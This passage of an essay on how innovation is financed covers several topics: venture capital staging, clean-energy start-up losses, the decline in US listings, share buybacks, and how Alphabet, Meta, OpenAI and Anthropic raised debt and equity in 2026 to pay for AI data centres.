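Lerner and the economist Ramana Nanda reviewed the research in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* (2020) and concluded that venture capital suits only a narrow range of technologies. It works best where a company can find out quickly and cheaply whether its product works and whether anyone wants it.

The reason is that investors who pay in stages can stop. Suppose a start-up needs $10 million in all and has a one in ten chance of being worth $80 million. Anyone who pays the whole sum at once spends $10 million on something worth $8 million on average. Now suppose that an early test shows whether the company will succeed:

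**expected gain = chance of success × (value if it succeeds − cost after the test) − cost of the test**

If the test costs $1 million and the rest of the work costs $9 million, the expected gain is 0.1 × (80 − 9) − 1, or $6.1 million. If the test costs $8 million and the rest costs $2 million, investors lose $0.2 million on average, even though the company's prospects and total cost are the same. Real tests are less conclusive and therefore worth less. A railway is closer to the second case, because its promoters learned how much traffic it would carry only after they had built most of it.

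*Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) tests this reasoning using a change in 2006, when Amazon began to rent out storage and computing power by the hour. Until then, an internet start-up had to buy enough servers for many customers who might never come. The paper compares sectors that benefited from Amazon's service, such as online shops and social networks, with sectors that did not, before and after 2006.

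In the sectors that benefited from cloud computing, the first round of funding shrank by an average of 20%, but start-ups that survived for three years or more raised as much in total as before. Renting servers costs more than buying them for a company that uses them heavily. Dropbox, which stores people's files, started in 2007 on Amazon's computers and moved to its own after 2015, when it was large enough to save money that way. So the cloud mainly delayed large spending until investors knew whether a company deserved the money.

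Investors then backed nearly twice as many start-ups each year in these sectors, but they took fewer board seats and abandoned more companies after the first round. More of the start-ups failed. The start-ups that raised a second round had increased in value by nearly 20% more than comparable companies in other sectors, which suggests that investors were backing more long shots and not simply worse companies. Technologies that were slow and costly to test received a smaller share of the new investments.

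The episode also complicates Levine's description of websites as businesses that need little capital. The start-ups still needed computers, but Amazon bought them and rented them out, so part of the industry's capital expenditure moved from hundreds of small companies to Amazon.

### Clean energy after 2006

Venture funds did try to finance factories. They invested $1.75 billion in clean energy start-ups in 2006, several times as much as in earlier years, and more than $5 billion in 2008. Fuel prices were rising, governments were offering subsidies, and John Doerr of the venture firm Kleiner Perkins predicted that green technology would be bigger than the internet. By the end of 2011 the funds had invested more than $25 billion, and they lost over half of it.

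Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan looked up every company they could find in clean energy, software and medicine that raised its first main round, or A round, between 2006 and 2011. They estimated what the investors in that round had got back by the end of 2014. More than 90% of the clean energy companies that started after 2007 failed to return even the original investment. Results differed enormously by type of company:

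| Type of clean energy company | Returned per dollar invested in the A round |
|---|---:|
| New materials, chemicals or processes | about $0.17 |
| New combinations of existing hardware | $0.05 |
| Software and software-based devices | about $3.50 |
| Finance and construction using proven technology | $0.25 |
| Other | $0.20 |

A-round investors lost over $600 million on the companies with new materials or processes. Working out the science took longer than the three to five years that venture funds prefer to wait. Many of these companies then needed hundreds of millions of dollars for a factory while they were still developing the technology, and their products had to compete on price with ordinary solar panels or petrol. They faced the expensive test described in the example above. Solyndra, which made tube-shaped solar panels, went bankrupt despite more than $500 million in federal loan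 guarantees. Better Place raised nearly $1 billion for electric cars and charging stations and also went bankrupt.

Bad timing, rather than the method of funding, may explain why so many of these companies failed. Fracking made natural gas cheap, Chinese factories flooded the market with solar panels, and credit dried up in the financial crisis. Gaddy and colleagues accept that all this hurt, but think most of the companies would have failed anyway, and point to the good results of energy software in the same years. That comparison doesn't settle the question, because a company selling thermostats doesn't have to match the price of Chinese solar panels. The software results also owe a lot to one company, the thermostat maker Nest, which Google bought for $3.2 billion. Without Nest, the annual return on all clean energy companies that started in 2010 falls from 45% to −23%.

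Factory costs alone don't seem to explain why venture funds did worse with clean energy than with medicine, since drug companies are also slow and expensive to build. The study attributes the difference to big pharmaceutical companies, which buy start-ups whose drugs have passed an early trial, whereas oil companies and electric utilities rarely bought clean energy start-ups. The gap in its figures is small, with 6% of the medical companies and just under 4% of the clean energy ones finding a buyer on good terms. Still, the argument makes sense, because a venture fund can start a company that will need billions if it can sell it to a richer buyer before the largest costs come due.

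Sometimes the stock market provided the money. Tesla falls outside the study because it raised its A round of $7.5 million in 2004. When it went public in 2010, that investment was worth about 26 times as much. Tesla kept selling shares as it built car factories, raising about $12 billion in 2020. Its capital expenditure that year was only about $3 billion, and much of the rest stayed in the bank. Even so, Tesla was raising construction money from public shareholders in the middle of Levine's second phase.

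Few others followed it. Venture investment in clean energy had fallen to $2 billion by 2013, and founders started 24 companies that year, down from 75 in 2007.

### Fewer listed companies

Until the late 1990s, a successful start-up often went public within about four years of its first venture funding. Then IPOs became much rarer. Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2015), in *The U.S. Listing Gap*, count 8,025 companies on American exchanges in 1996 and 4,101 in 2012. Over the same years, the number elsewhere rose from 30,734 to 39,427. *The Incredible Shrinking Market*, from Advisor Perspectives, uses a broader count of American companies, which fell 38%, from 8,823 in 1996 to 5,492 in 2026.

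Companies were joining the stock market more slowly and leaving it faster. Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz estimated how many listed companies there would have been if both rates had stayed at their 1975 to 1996 averages. They attribute 54% of the shortfall to fewer new listings and 46% to more delistings. From 1997 to 2012, 8,327 companies left the exchanges, 4,957 of them because another company had bought them. A merger doesn't end the acquired company's business, so the halving in the number of listed companies overstates how much business had left the stock market.

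The decline was already well under way when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which many people blame for it, tightened the rules for listed companies after the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The number of listed companies fell in 48 of the 49 industries the study examined, so the shrinking of particular industries does not explain the decline. Another theory is that technology now moves so fast that a small company does better to sell itself to a large one. Doidge and colleagues object that this should have reduced listings in other countries too.

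An American cause is therefore more likely, and one candidate is the National Securities Markets Improvement Act, which became law in October 1996. Until then, a private company selling shares to investors in several states had to comply with each state's securities law, and a venture fund with more than 100 investors had to register and be regulated like a mutual fund. The act lifted the state requirement for sales to qualified buyers. It also let funds take any number of investors without registering, provided that each individual had at least $5 million in investments and each institution at least $25 million.

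Ewens and Farre-Mensa (2018), in *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs*, argue that this law allowed companies to put off going public. If they are right, the law should have helped older start-ups most, because they need large sums from many investors. After 1996, older start-ups did become more likely than young ones to raise money from investors in other states, especially where the old state rules had been unusual. Funds that specialised in older start-ups grew by 40% more than funds for young ones. The results hold when information technology funds are excluded, so the internet boom probably doesn't explain them.

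Start-ups at least four years old raised $1.3 billion privately in 1995 and $33 billion in 2015, according to *Regulatory Changes, Private Equity Markets, and the Decline of IPOs* (2020), a National Bureau of Economic Research digest of the later results. Of the companies that got their first venture money in 1994, 26% eventually went public, compared with 2 to 3% of those that started in 2000 or later. That contrast exaggerates the effect of the law, because the 1994 group reached the height of the dot-com boom five years after its first funding, when almost any internet company could go public, while the later group started just as the boom ended.

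For the funding of big projects, the more relevant start-ups are those that raised more than $150 million within seven years of their first venture round. Among these, 83% of those from before 1997 raised that much by going public, compared with 42% of the later ones. The number of companies raising that much each year hardly changed. This suggests that private investors took over funding that the stock market had provided, without adding much to the number of young companies that raised large sums.

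The founders seem to have wanted their companies to stay private. A listed company has to publish its accounts and answer to shareholders it did not choose, and its founder can lose control of it. Venture funds have more reason to want an IPO, because it lets them sell their shares. Ewens and Farre-Mensa studied founders who started companies when their state's pension funds had unusually large sums to invest in local venture funds. Those founders got better terms and kept larger stakes, and their companies were less likely to have gone public or been sold within seven years.

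### Private investors with $100 billion

The JOBS Act of 2012 made it even easier for companies to stay private. Under the earlier rule, a company with more than $10 million of assets and 500 shareholders had to publish accounts almost as if it were listed. Start-ups that paid their staff in shares could reach 500 quickly, as Google and Facebook had. The Act raised the limit to 2,000, as long as fewer than 500 lacked substantial wealth or income, and it didn't count employees who had received their shares as pay. It also simplified IPOs for smaller companies, so its overall effect on listings is hard to judge, but it can't have caused their decline, which began in 1996.

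By 2015, more than three-quarters of the private money for older start-ups came from investors other than traditional venture funds. These included hedge funds, private equity firms and mutual funds. Mutual funds had regularly bought shares in IPOs and now bought earlier, but Ewens and Farre-Mensa found that they never supplied more than 15% of the non-venture money. Capital Gains' *Why Do Companies Wait so Long to IPO?* suggests that funds regretted how much growth they had left to public shareholders in companies like Oracle, which went public when it was worth $270 million.

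Governments with savings to invest also joined in. In 2017 the Japanese technology company SoftBank launched its Vision Fund with nearly $100 billion, including $45 billion from Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund and $15 billion from Abu Dhabi's. The Vision Fund was about as large as 200 of the $500 million funds described earlier combined. It could have invested about $10 billion in one company without exceeding a limit of a tenth of its money.

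A fund of that size needs an even larger buyer when it wants to sell its stakes. SoftBank and its fund put more than $10 billion into WeWork, which leased offices and rented them out by the desk. WeWork tried to go public in 2019 but withdrew the offer because investors thought the price was far too high, and it went bankrupt in 2023.

As with IPOs, the headline size of a private deal can far exceed the cash the company receives. In January 2018 a group led by SoftBank bought about $9 billion of shares in Uber, but Uber received only $1.25 billion, and the rest went to earlier shareholders.

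### More shares retired than sold

While start-ups were raising billions privately, established companies were sending far larger sums to their shareholders. The longest official series is FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Corporate Equities; Liability, Transactions*, from the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. It records net share issuance by American nonfinancial companies in every year since 1946:

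| Period | Net share issuance ($ billion) |
|---|---:|
| 1946–49 | 4.3 |
| 1950s | 19.5 |
| 1960s | 11.5 |
| 1970s | 55.3 |
| 1980s | −557.3 |
| 1990s | −493.6 |
| 2000s | −1,831.7 |
| 2010s | −3,599.5 |
| 2020–24 | −1,740.0 |

These totals are in nominal dollars, so inflation and economic growth make the later figures look larger. As a share of GDP, net issuance reached its post-war high in 1971, at about 1%. Its low was in 2007, when companies retired $541 billion more in shares than they sold, or 3.7% of GDP. Since 1984, net issuance has been positive only from 1991 to 1993.

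In the early rows, net issuance is positive but tiny, even though companies were building on a huge scale in the 1950s and 1960s. This doesn't fit very well with the three-phase story, which implies that issuance should have been high then. American industry paid for its plants mostly out of profits and borrowing, as O'Sullivan found it had done before the First World War.

The change in the 1980s came too early for websites to have caused it. Corporate raiders were borrowing money to buy listed companies, whose shares then disappeared from the market. The Federal Reserve (2017) counts shares as retired when a domestic company buys another company for cash, or when a foreign company buys an American one with cash or its own shares, so a negative figure can reflect takeovers as well as buybacks. In the year to September 2023, companies retired $622 billion of shares through buybacks and $309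 billion, a third of the total, through takeovers, according to charts of Federal Reserve data by the investment research firm Yardeni Research.

Companies also issued $560 billion of new shares that year, according to the same data, but only $48 billion of this came from IPOs and later public offerings. The rest presumably included private funding rounds and shares for employees. Companies spent 13 times as much on buybacks as they raised from the public, though it was a quiet year for IPOs.

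The fibre boom does not show up in the figures for net share issuance. From 1996 to 2000, while Global Crossing and its rivals were selling shares and bonds, American companies as a whole retired $463 billion more in shares than they issued.

### Does the stock market drain companies?

In *Corporate Finance in the Theory of Innovative Enterprise*, Lazonick (2026) thinks these figures show what the American stock market is for, and he takes Apple as his main example. Apple raised $97 million when it went public in 1980 and has not sold shares to the public since. Between 2013 and 2025 it spent $816.5 billion on buybacks, more than 8,000 times what it had raised, and $172.1 billion on dividends. Buybacks and dividends together exceeded its profits over the period.

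In 2013 the financier Carl Icahn bought $3.6 billion of Apple's shares from other shareholders and demanded that the company spend $150 billion on buybacks. He sold in 2016 with a profit of $2 billion. Lazonick refuses to call him an investor because none of Icahn's money reached Apple, and describes the buybacks as payments to "a protection racket".

Apple is an extreme case, but other large companies have also spent heavily on buybacks. Lazonick follows 216 that were on the stock market from 1981 to 2019. They spent 4.4% of their profits on buybacks in the first three years and 62.2% in the last three. With dividends, the later figure was 112%, so they were also drawing on savings, borrowing or selling assets. Lazonick puts much of the blame on a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 1982. It protects a company from charges of manipulating its share price if, among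 other conditions, it buys no more than a quarter of the average daily trading volume. He also blames the 1996 law that helped start-ups stay private, because it let hedge funds grow large enough to pressure big companies.

Defenders of buybacks reply that shareholders can move the cash to companies with better uses for it. In a 1989 article, the economist Michael Jensen argued that managers and owners of listed companies often want different things. On this view, managers with more cash than good ideas tend to spend it on bad ones, and shareholders are right to ask for the cash. Lazonick lists self-driving cars among the projects Apple should have kept funding, although he notes that Apple failed at them. A defender of buybacks would use the same example to argue that Apple should return its cash to shareholders.

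In *Short-Termism and Capital Flows* (2019), Jesse Fried and Charles Wang of Harvard also dispute the arithmetic. They accept that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, paid out 96% of their profits from 2007 to 2016. But when they include smaller listed companies and subtract the new shares that companies issued, the figure is 41%. This is a fair correction to the claim that companies keep nothing to invest, but it is less helpful for showing who funds construction, because the new shares include those given to employees, which can save a company wages but don't bring in money from the stock market.

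Lazonick himself describes one industry where the stock market does pay for costly and uncertain work. Biotechnology companies typically go public about five years after they start, rarely with a product to sell, and issue shares to fund their research. He rightly objects that their founders and early backers can get rich even if no medicine results, but the money raised still pays for research.

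Some cash from old companies clearly reaches new ones. In 2015, however, American companies retired $506 billion more in shares than they issued, while all start-ups at least four years old raised only $33 billion privately. This gap doesn't refute the reply, which requires only that good projects find money. If the software companies of 2015 could raise all they wanted, the rest of the cash was free to go elsewhere.

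Clean energy is a harder case for defenders of buybacks. From 2006 to 2011, companies retired $2 trillion more in shares than they issued, about 80 times what venture funds invested in clean energy over the same period. Shareholders had more than enough cash to build solar factories, but few wanted to after the first losses.

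## Alphabet, Meta and the other large cloud companies: from cash flow to new shares

Five listed companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, build most of the data centres that run AI. Until recently they paid for them out of profits and usually had plenty left over for buybacks. In *Financing the AI boom*, a January paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) argued that the spending had become too large to fund this way and expected debt to fill the gap. Their only sentence on new shares suggested that selling them might be "neither timely nor cost-effective". AI companies' share prices were volatile, opportunities to sell were rare, and existing owners would have to give up part of their company to pay for projects that take years to earn anything.

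The companies borrowed much more, but they also started selling shares. Oracle, which already had heavy debts, announced on 1 February plans to raise $45 billion to $50 billion during 2026, about half of it from shares and securities that convert into shares. Alphabet followed in June and Meta in October. Both were still profitable and could easily have borrowed, so their share sales are a better test than Oracle's of whether the stock market is paying for construction again.

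### When profits stopped covering the spending

Alphabet's accounts show how quickly its position changed:

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Operating cash flow | 125.3 | 164.7 | 127.1 |
| minus capital expenditure | 52.5 | 91.4 | 132.0 |
| **Free cash flow** | **72.8** | **73.3** | **−4.8** |

In 2024 Alphabet spent 42% of its operating cash flow on data centres and other long-lived assets, and bought back $62.2 billion of its own shares. This capital expenditure rose by 74% in 2025, but operating cash flow grew enough to keep free cash flow level. In 2026 operating cash flow no longer kept up with capital expenditure.

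The third quarter was the worst so far for Alphabet's free cash flow. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that capital expenditure more than doubled from a year earlier, to $51.4 billion, while operating cash flow fell by 13% to $42.3 billion. Operating cash flow fell partly because Alphabet has begun selling complete systems built around its own AI chips, and it has to pay for the hardware before customers pay for the systems. Its inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September.

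The other companies are on a similar path. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the spending of four of them, leaving out Oracle:

| Capital expenditure ($ billion) | July–September 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | about 45 | over 140 | 170 |
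| **Total** | **over 210** | **over 640** | **720–740** |

In all of 2024 the same four companies spent about $250 billion. Their combined free cash flow was $209 billion in the year to September 2025 and $62 billion in the year to September 2026, so as a group they still covered their capital expenditure from their own businesses. But each company has to fund its own spending, and in the third quarter free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Meta's was −$2.1 billion, compared with $10.6 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

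These figures also understate how much is being built, because separate companies own, and borrow to pay for, some of the data centres the cloud companies use.

Alphabet and Meta first responded by borrowing, and on this point the BIS economists were right. Alphabet's long-term debt was $10.9 billion at the end of 2024, $46.5 billion a year later and $98.2 billion in June 2026. It sold another $28.7 billion of notes (a kind of bond) in the third quarter. One of its notes falls due in 2126. Meta's long-term debt reached $80.9 billion in September, almost as much as the $82.5 billion it held in cash and securities, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches US$35B stock offering to fund AI expansion* (2026).

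### Alphabet's $84.75 billion plan

The share sale that prompted Levine's column grew to a planned $84.75 billion, in several parts. Alphabet sold common shares and convertible preferred shares to the public. Berkshire Hathaway, the conglomerate that Warren Buffett built, agreed to invest $10 billion. Alphabet also set up an at-the-market programme, which lets a listed company sell new shares gradually at the going price.

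Alphabet's second-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), shows that by the end of June the company had received $30.5 billion for common shares and $19.1 billion for preferred shares, after costs. Alphabet raised another $12.4 billion from shares between July and September, probably through the at-the-market programme. The total is about $62 billion, or 73% of the plan.

The same report contains enough detail to apply the accounting identity to the first half of 2026 and compare it with a year earlier:

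| $ million | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Operating cash flow | 63,897 | 84,859 |
| minus dividends | 4,977 | 5,231 |
| minus buybacks | 28,306 | 0 |
| minus payments linked to employees' shares | 5,731 | 12,056 |
| plus net borrowing | 12,981 | 50,973 |
| plus common shares sold | 0 | 30,499 |
| plus convertible preferred shares sold | 0 | 19,063 |
| minus takeovers and intangible assets | 353 | 33,697 |
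| minus stakes in unlisted companies | 1,439 | 20,384 |
| minus increase in cash and marketable securities | −3,490 | 34,987 |
| plus other items | 81 | 1,559 |
| **Capital expenditure** | **39,643** | **80,598** |

In the first half of 2026, Alphabet's operating cash flow more than covered its capital expenditure on construction and equipment, but dividends and payments linked to employees' shares left it $13.0 billion short. Yet it raised $100.5 billion from lenders and shareholders. It spent $54 billion of this on takeovers and stakes in other companies and put $35 billion aside.

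So the June share sale paid for very little construction in the first half of the year. Alphabet could reply that cash is interchangeable, and that without the sale it would have had to choose between its takeovers and its data centres, but timing better explains why it raised most of the money. Huang and Ritter found that companies often hold the proceeds of a share sale for a year or two, and Alphabet will need its money soon. It has to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for 2026. If operating cash flow stays at its third-quarter level, it will fall $21 billion to $31 billion short of that spending, and Alphabet expects to spend significantly more in 2027.

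Ending buybacks also helped. Alphabet spent $28.3 billion buying back shares in the earlier half-year and raised $49.6 billion by selling new ones in the later one. The cancelled buybacks account for more than a third of that $77.9 billion change.

Alphabet meant to use part of the money it raised in June to cover taxes on employees' shares, not to pay for computing. Employees owe income tax on the shares Alphabet gives them, and the company can keep some of those shares and pay the tax in cash on their behalf. Selling new shares to raise that cash roughly replaces the ones it kept, but doesn't fund new computing capacity. The payments linked to employees' shares came to $12.1 billion in the first half of 2026, equal to almost a quarter of what Alphabet raised from new shares in that period.

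Alphabet needs outside money despite reporting a large profit, much of which was not cash. Its net income for the half-year was $174.8 billion, including $135.8 billion of investment gains before tax, most of them on paper. Its largest listed holding was $94 billion of shares in the rocket company SpaceX, which it could not yet sell.

### Meta's shares for later delivery

On 26 October Meta launched an offer of about $35 billion, its first issue of new stock since 2013 (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*). It planned to sell $22.5 billion of common shares and $12.5 billion of preferred shares. Investor demand led Meta to increase the common share offer to $25 billion, bringing the total to $37.5 billion.

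Meta has not yet received any money for the common shares, because it sold them through a forward sale, an agreement to deliver shares later at a price fixed now. EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026) gives the final terms, and the arrangement works like this:

1. Companies belonging to Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs agree to provide 40 million Meta shares. They may borrow existing shares from other investors to do so.
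2. The underwriters, the banks handling the offer, sell those shares to the public at $625 each, or $25 billion in total. Meta gets nothing at this point.
3. On one or more dates up to 19 November 2027, Meta creates 40 million new shares and delivers them to the two banks' companies.
4. They pay Meta about $24.9 billion and can use the new shares to repay the ones they borrowed.

The public has therefore already paid, but the banks still hold the cash. Meta will get about $622 a share whether the market price at delivery is $400 or $900, though agreements of this kind normally adjust the agreed price slightly for interest and dividends. In the meantime, it doesn't have to issue shares for money it can't use yet. The 40 million shares amount to about 1.6% of the company.

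Like Meta, a British railway in 1845 agreed a price at the start and received most of its cash later. But the railway had to collect from thousands of shareholders, some of whom could not pay, while Meta has to collect from two large banks.

### Preferred shares that have to convert

Both companies also sold mandatory convertible preferred shares. These pay a fixed dividend, usually for three years, and then automatically convert into common shares, so the company never has to pay back the money it raised. Holders of Global Crossing's preferred shares, by contrast, could choose whether to convert, and refused when the price fell.

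Meta sold its preferred shares as depositary shares, each representing a twentieth of a preferred share. It offered 250 million of them at $50 each, for a total of $12.5 billion. A whole preferred share therefore costs $1,000.

The number of common shares that a holder eventually gets depends on the market price at the time. Suppose that common shares trade at $625 when a company issues a $1,000 preferred share, and that the terms set an upper price of $781.25, which is 25% higher. These terms are invented, but the pattern is typical:

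| Price of a common share at conversion | Common shares received | Their value |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $500 | 1.60 | $800 |
| $625 | 1.60 | $1,000 |
| $700 | 1.43 | $1,000 |
| $781.25 | 1.28 | $1,000 |
| $900 | 1.28 | $1,152 |

The holder takes the whole loss if the price falls and misses the first 25% of any rise, and the dividend compensates for this. Alphabet pays 6.25% a year on its preferred shares, or about $1.2 billion. In return, it will issue fewer new shares if its share price rises. It also bought capped call options for $1.0 billion, which would offset part of the dilution in that case.

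The economic risk is close to that of common shares, so it makes sense to count these sales as share issuance. But holders get a steady income at first, which attracts investors who would otherwise buy bonds.

### The $60 billion that Meta has not started selling

Meta also announced an at-the-market programme of up to $60 billion, which would bring the total to about $95 billion. As of late October, Meta had not agreed terms with anyone and did not expect to start before the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More* (2026). The programme cannot start until Meta creates a new class of non-voting shares, Class C, which it can do from 19 January 2027. Meta will first give every shareholder one Class C share for each share they own.

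The new class of shares protects the control of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, who holds 60.6% of the votes (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*). According to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), companies linked to Zuckerberg and his wife held 56.1% of the votes, enough to approve the change in writing without a shareholder meeting or other shareholders' support. A committee of independent directors had recommended the change first.

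A single programme of this size would barely threaten Zuckerberg's control, because his main shares carry ten votes each. If Meta sold $60 billion of ordinary voting shares at $625 each, his proportion of the votes would fall by only about one percentage point. The non-voting Class C shares matter more if Meta expects to keep selling shares for years, and the same document lists employee pay among their uses. Zuckerberg also signed an agreement limiting his own sales of Class C shares. Without it, he could have sold half of his stake in the company and kept all his votes.

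### How much of the spending new shares covered

From January to September 2026, Alphabet sold about $62 billion of new shares, equal to about 12% of the more than $515 billion in capital expenditure by the four companies in Fitzgerald's count. Together with Meta's $12.5 billion of preferred shares, Alphabet's new shares equal about 10% of the roughly $730 billion that the four plan to spend in the whole year.

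A generous count would include money that may not arrive in 2026. If Alphabet sold the rest of the shares in its June plan by the end of the year and Meta collected on its forward sale, the figure would be about 17%. If Oracle also raised $25 billion from shares, as its February plan implied, the figure would be about 20%, which is too high because it leaves out Oracle's own capital expenditure. All these percentages also assume that the money went into construction, but Alphabet spent much of it on other things or saved it.

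New shares are therefore a minor source of money for the cloud companies so far, but they could soon become a larger one. Fitzgerald thinks the four are likely to spend a trillion dollars in 2027, and operating cash flow would have to rise very fast to keep up. Amazon has the largest plan, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company can fund it.

### How shareholders reacted

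On 19 October, two days before Meta reported its results, one of its executives sold shares at $707.20 (Griffin, 2026, *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ:META) COO Javier Olivan Sells 946 Shares of Stock*). The offer price a week later was 12% lower. The offer does not explain the whole fall, because in between Meta had raised the lower end of its spending forecast and reported a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement. On 30 November the share price was $630.99, 1% above the offer price (InsiderPost, 2026, *Olivan Javier filed a notice of share sale; launch of Muse Charm*).

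*Alphabet stock drops after profit and sales fall* (Love and Alba, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell by more than 10% in after-hours trading on 28 October, when the company published its third-quarter results. Again, investors were reacting to much more than new shares, but the drop illustrates one of the BIS objections. If a company sells shares gradually, bad news can lower the price of those it has yet to sell, and after a 10% fall it has to sell 11% more shares to raise the same sum. Meta's forward sale avoids this problem by fixing the price in advance.

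### Why not just borrow?

Alphabet and Meta made an unusual choice, since Huang and Ritter found that profitable companies that run short of cash usually borrow.

Whether selling shares is expensive depends on what happens to profits. In the second quarter Alphabet sold roughly 86 million common shares, allowing for those it gave to employees. They brought in $30.4 billion, or about $354 each, and made up 0.7% of the company. The new shareholders are entitled to 0.7% of whatever Alphabet earns, whereas a bond of the same size at 5%, a rate chosen for illustration, would cost $1.52 billion a year whatever happens:

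| Alphabet's annual operating profit | The new shareholders' 0.7% | As a percentage of the money raised |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $80 billion (half the current rate) | $0.57 billion | 1.9% |
| $161 billion (the current rate) | $1.13 billion | 3.7% |
| $322 billion (twice the current rate) | $2.26 billion | 7.4% |

Both costs are before tax, and the table excludes Alphabet's gains on investments. At current profits, selling shares costs Alphabet less than issuing the bond, but it becomes more expensive once profits rise by about a third. If AI is as profitable as Alphabet hopes, existing shareholders will have given up a good deal of the profit to new ones. Selling shares is still a kind of insurance, because the new shareholders will bear part of the loss if AI falls short. Investors may reasonably wonder why Alphabet wants that protection if it is confident in its data centres.

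One answer is that the insurance is cheap when share prices are high. Aldasoro and colleagues doubted that shares were the right way to raise money, but their findings give this view some support. Private lenders charged AI companies about the same interest margin as other borrowers, as if AI were an ordinary risk, while share prices implied enormous future profits. If shareholders are much more optimistic than lenders, a company should sell shares rather than borrow. The comparison is rough, though, because the loans in the study went mostly to companies smaller than Alphabet.

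The BIS economists' main argument for debt was that it can match the long life of a data centre. This is true of the buildings, which Alphabet expects to last between seven and 40 years. But about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. A 30-year bond that pays for servers will still be outstanding after four or five generations of them have been scrapped. If Alphabet borrowed for six years instead, it would have to repay the loan out of the profits from those servers, or find new lenders if the profits were late. It would not have to repay money raised by selling shares.

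The companies have also committed to large payments that don't count as debt. At the end of September Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not started. Meta had committed to spend about $825 billion. The payments are spread over many years, but Alphabet and Meta will owe much of the money even if demand for AI disappoints, just as they would owe interest on a bond. Larger commitments make borrowing riskier, which strengthens the case for raising at least some of the money from shareholders.

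## OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX: from private rounds to record share sales

The cloud companies rent much of their new computing to AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have paid a large part of the rent with investors' money. Until 2026 those investors bought their shares privately. Then SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk had merged with his AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion in an IPO in June. In November Anthropic raised $117.6 billion from an IPO and a private sale alongside it. Each IPO was the largest in history at the time, and each company raised more than Alphabet had from its share sales that year. It is less clear whether the money is used to build anything, because Anthropic rents nearly all of its computing.

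### Private rounds too large for venture funds

Researchers who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. They soon raised hundreds of millions of dollars, an amount that venture capital funds can provide together. Anthropic closed 15 funding rounds in four years, according to S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026).

The rounds also became far larger. OpenAI raised $40 billion in 2025 in a round led by SoftBank. In March 2026 it reported another round of $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In May Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. If venture funds of $500 million had each invested their limit of $50 million, the May round would have needed 1,300 of them.

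Little of this is venture capital in the ordinary sense. Of the four firms that led Anthropic's May round, only Sequoia Capital is a traditional venture firm, and it is a very large one. Altimeter, Dragoneer and Greenoaks mostly back older companies, and Altimeter also buys listed shares. The IPO came six months after the round, whereas venture investors can wait ten years for a chance to sell. It valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, which implies a gain of roughly 40% after allowing for the new money.

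Anthropic's suppliers invested in it too. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's preferred shares under an agreement signed in March, and Amazon bought about $5 billion under one signed in April, as Zinner (2026) describes in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Unlike venture funds, Google and Amazon also make money by selling computing power to Anthropic.

S&P Global estimates that AI companies took in over $200 billion in 2025, half of all technology funding. This total is wider than venture capital because it includes money from companies like Google. Funding is also very concentrated. OpenAI's $40 billion round equalled almost a fifth of the 2025 total, and the two rounds of March and May 2026 came to $187 billion, nearly as much as the whole AI industry raised in 2025. Most of the early favourites have not shared in this funding. Nine of the 14 leading start-ups in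 generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) at the beginning of 2024 had stalled two years later, and newer companies had overtaken them.

In December 2025, The Economist's *SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic fuel mega IPO ambitions* explained why such companies might outgrow private investors. The assets of private funds had been roughly flat since 2021, at just over $20 trillion, while the world's listed shares were worth about $130 trillion. The funds' own investors also wanted some cash back before they committed more. And because a private round has few participants, each investor has to risk more on a single company as rounds grow.

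### When the supplier is also an investor

Lucent's supplier financing in the 1990s took the form of loans, whereas cloud companies and chip makers now mostly buy shares in their customers. Suppose a cloud company invests 100 in an AI developer, and providing 100 worth of computing costs it 60:

1. The cloud company pays 100 for new shares in the developer. It records the shares as an asset, so the payment does not reduce its profit.
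2. The developer signs a contract to buy 100 of computing. The cloud company adds this to its backlog, the sales it has agreed but not yet made.
3. The cloud company provides the computing and the developer pays for it. The cloud company records revenue of 100 and a profit of 40.

The cloud company has received its 100 back but spent 60 on the computing, so it now owns the shares and has 60 less cash than at the start. If the developer later fails and the shares become worthless, the cloud company will have lost 60, although it had reported a profit of 40. If the developer prospers, the shares may be worth much more than 100.

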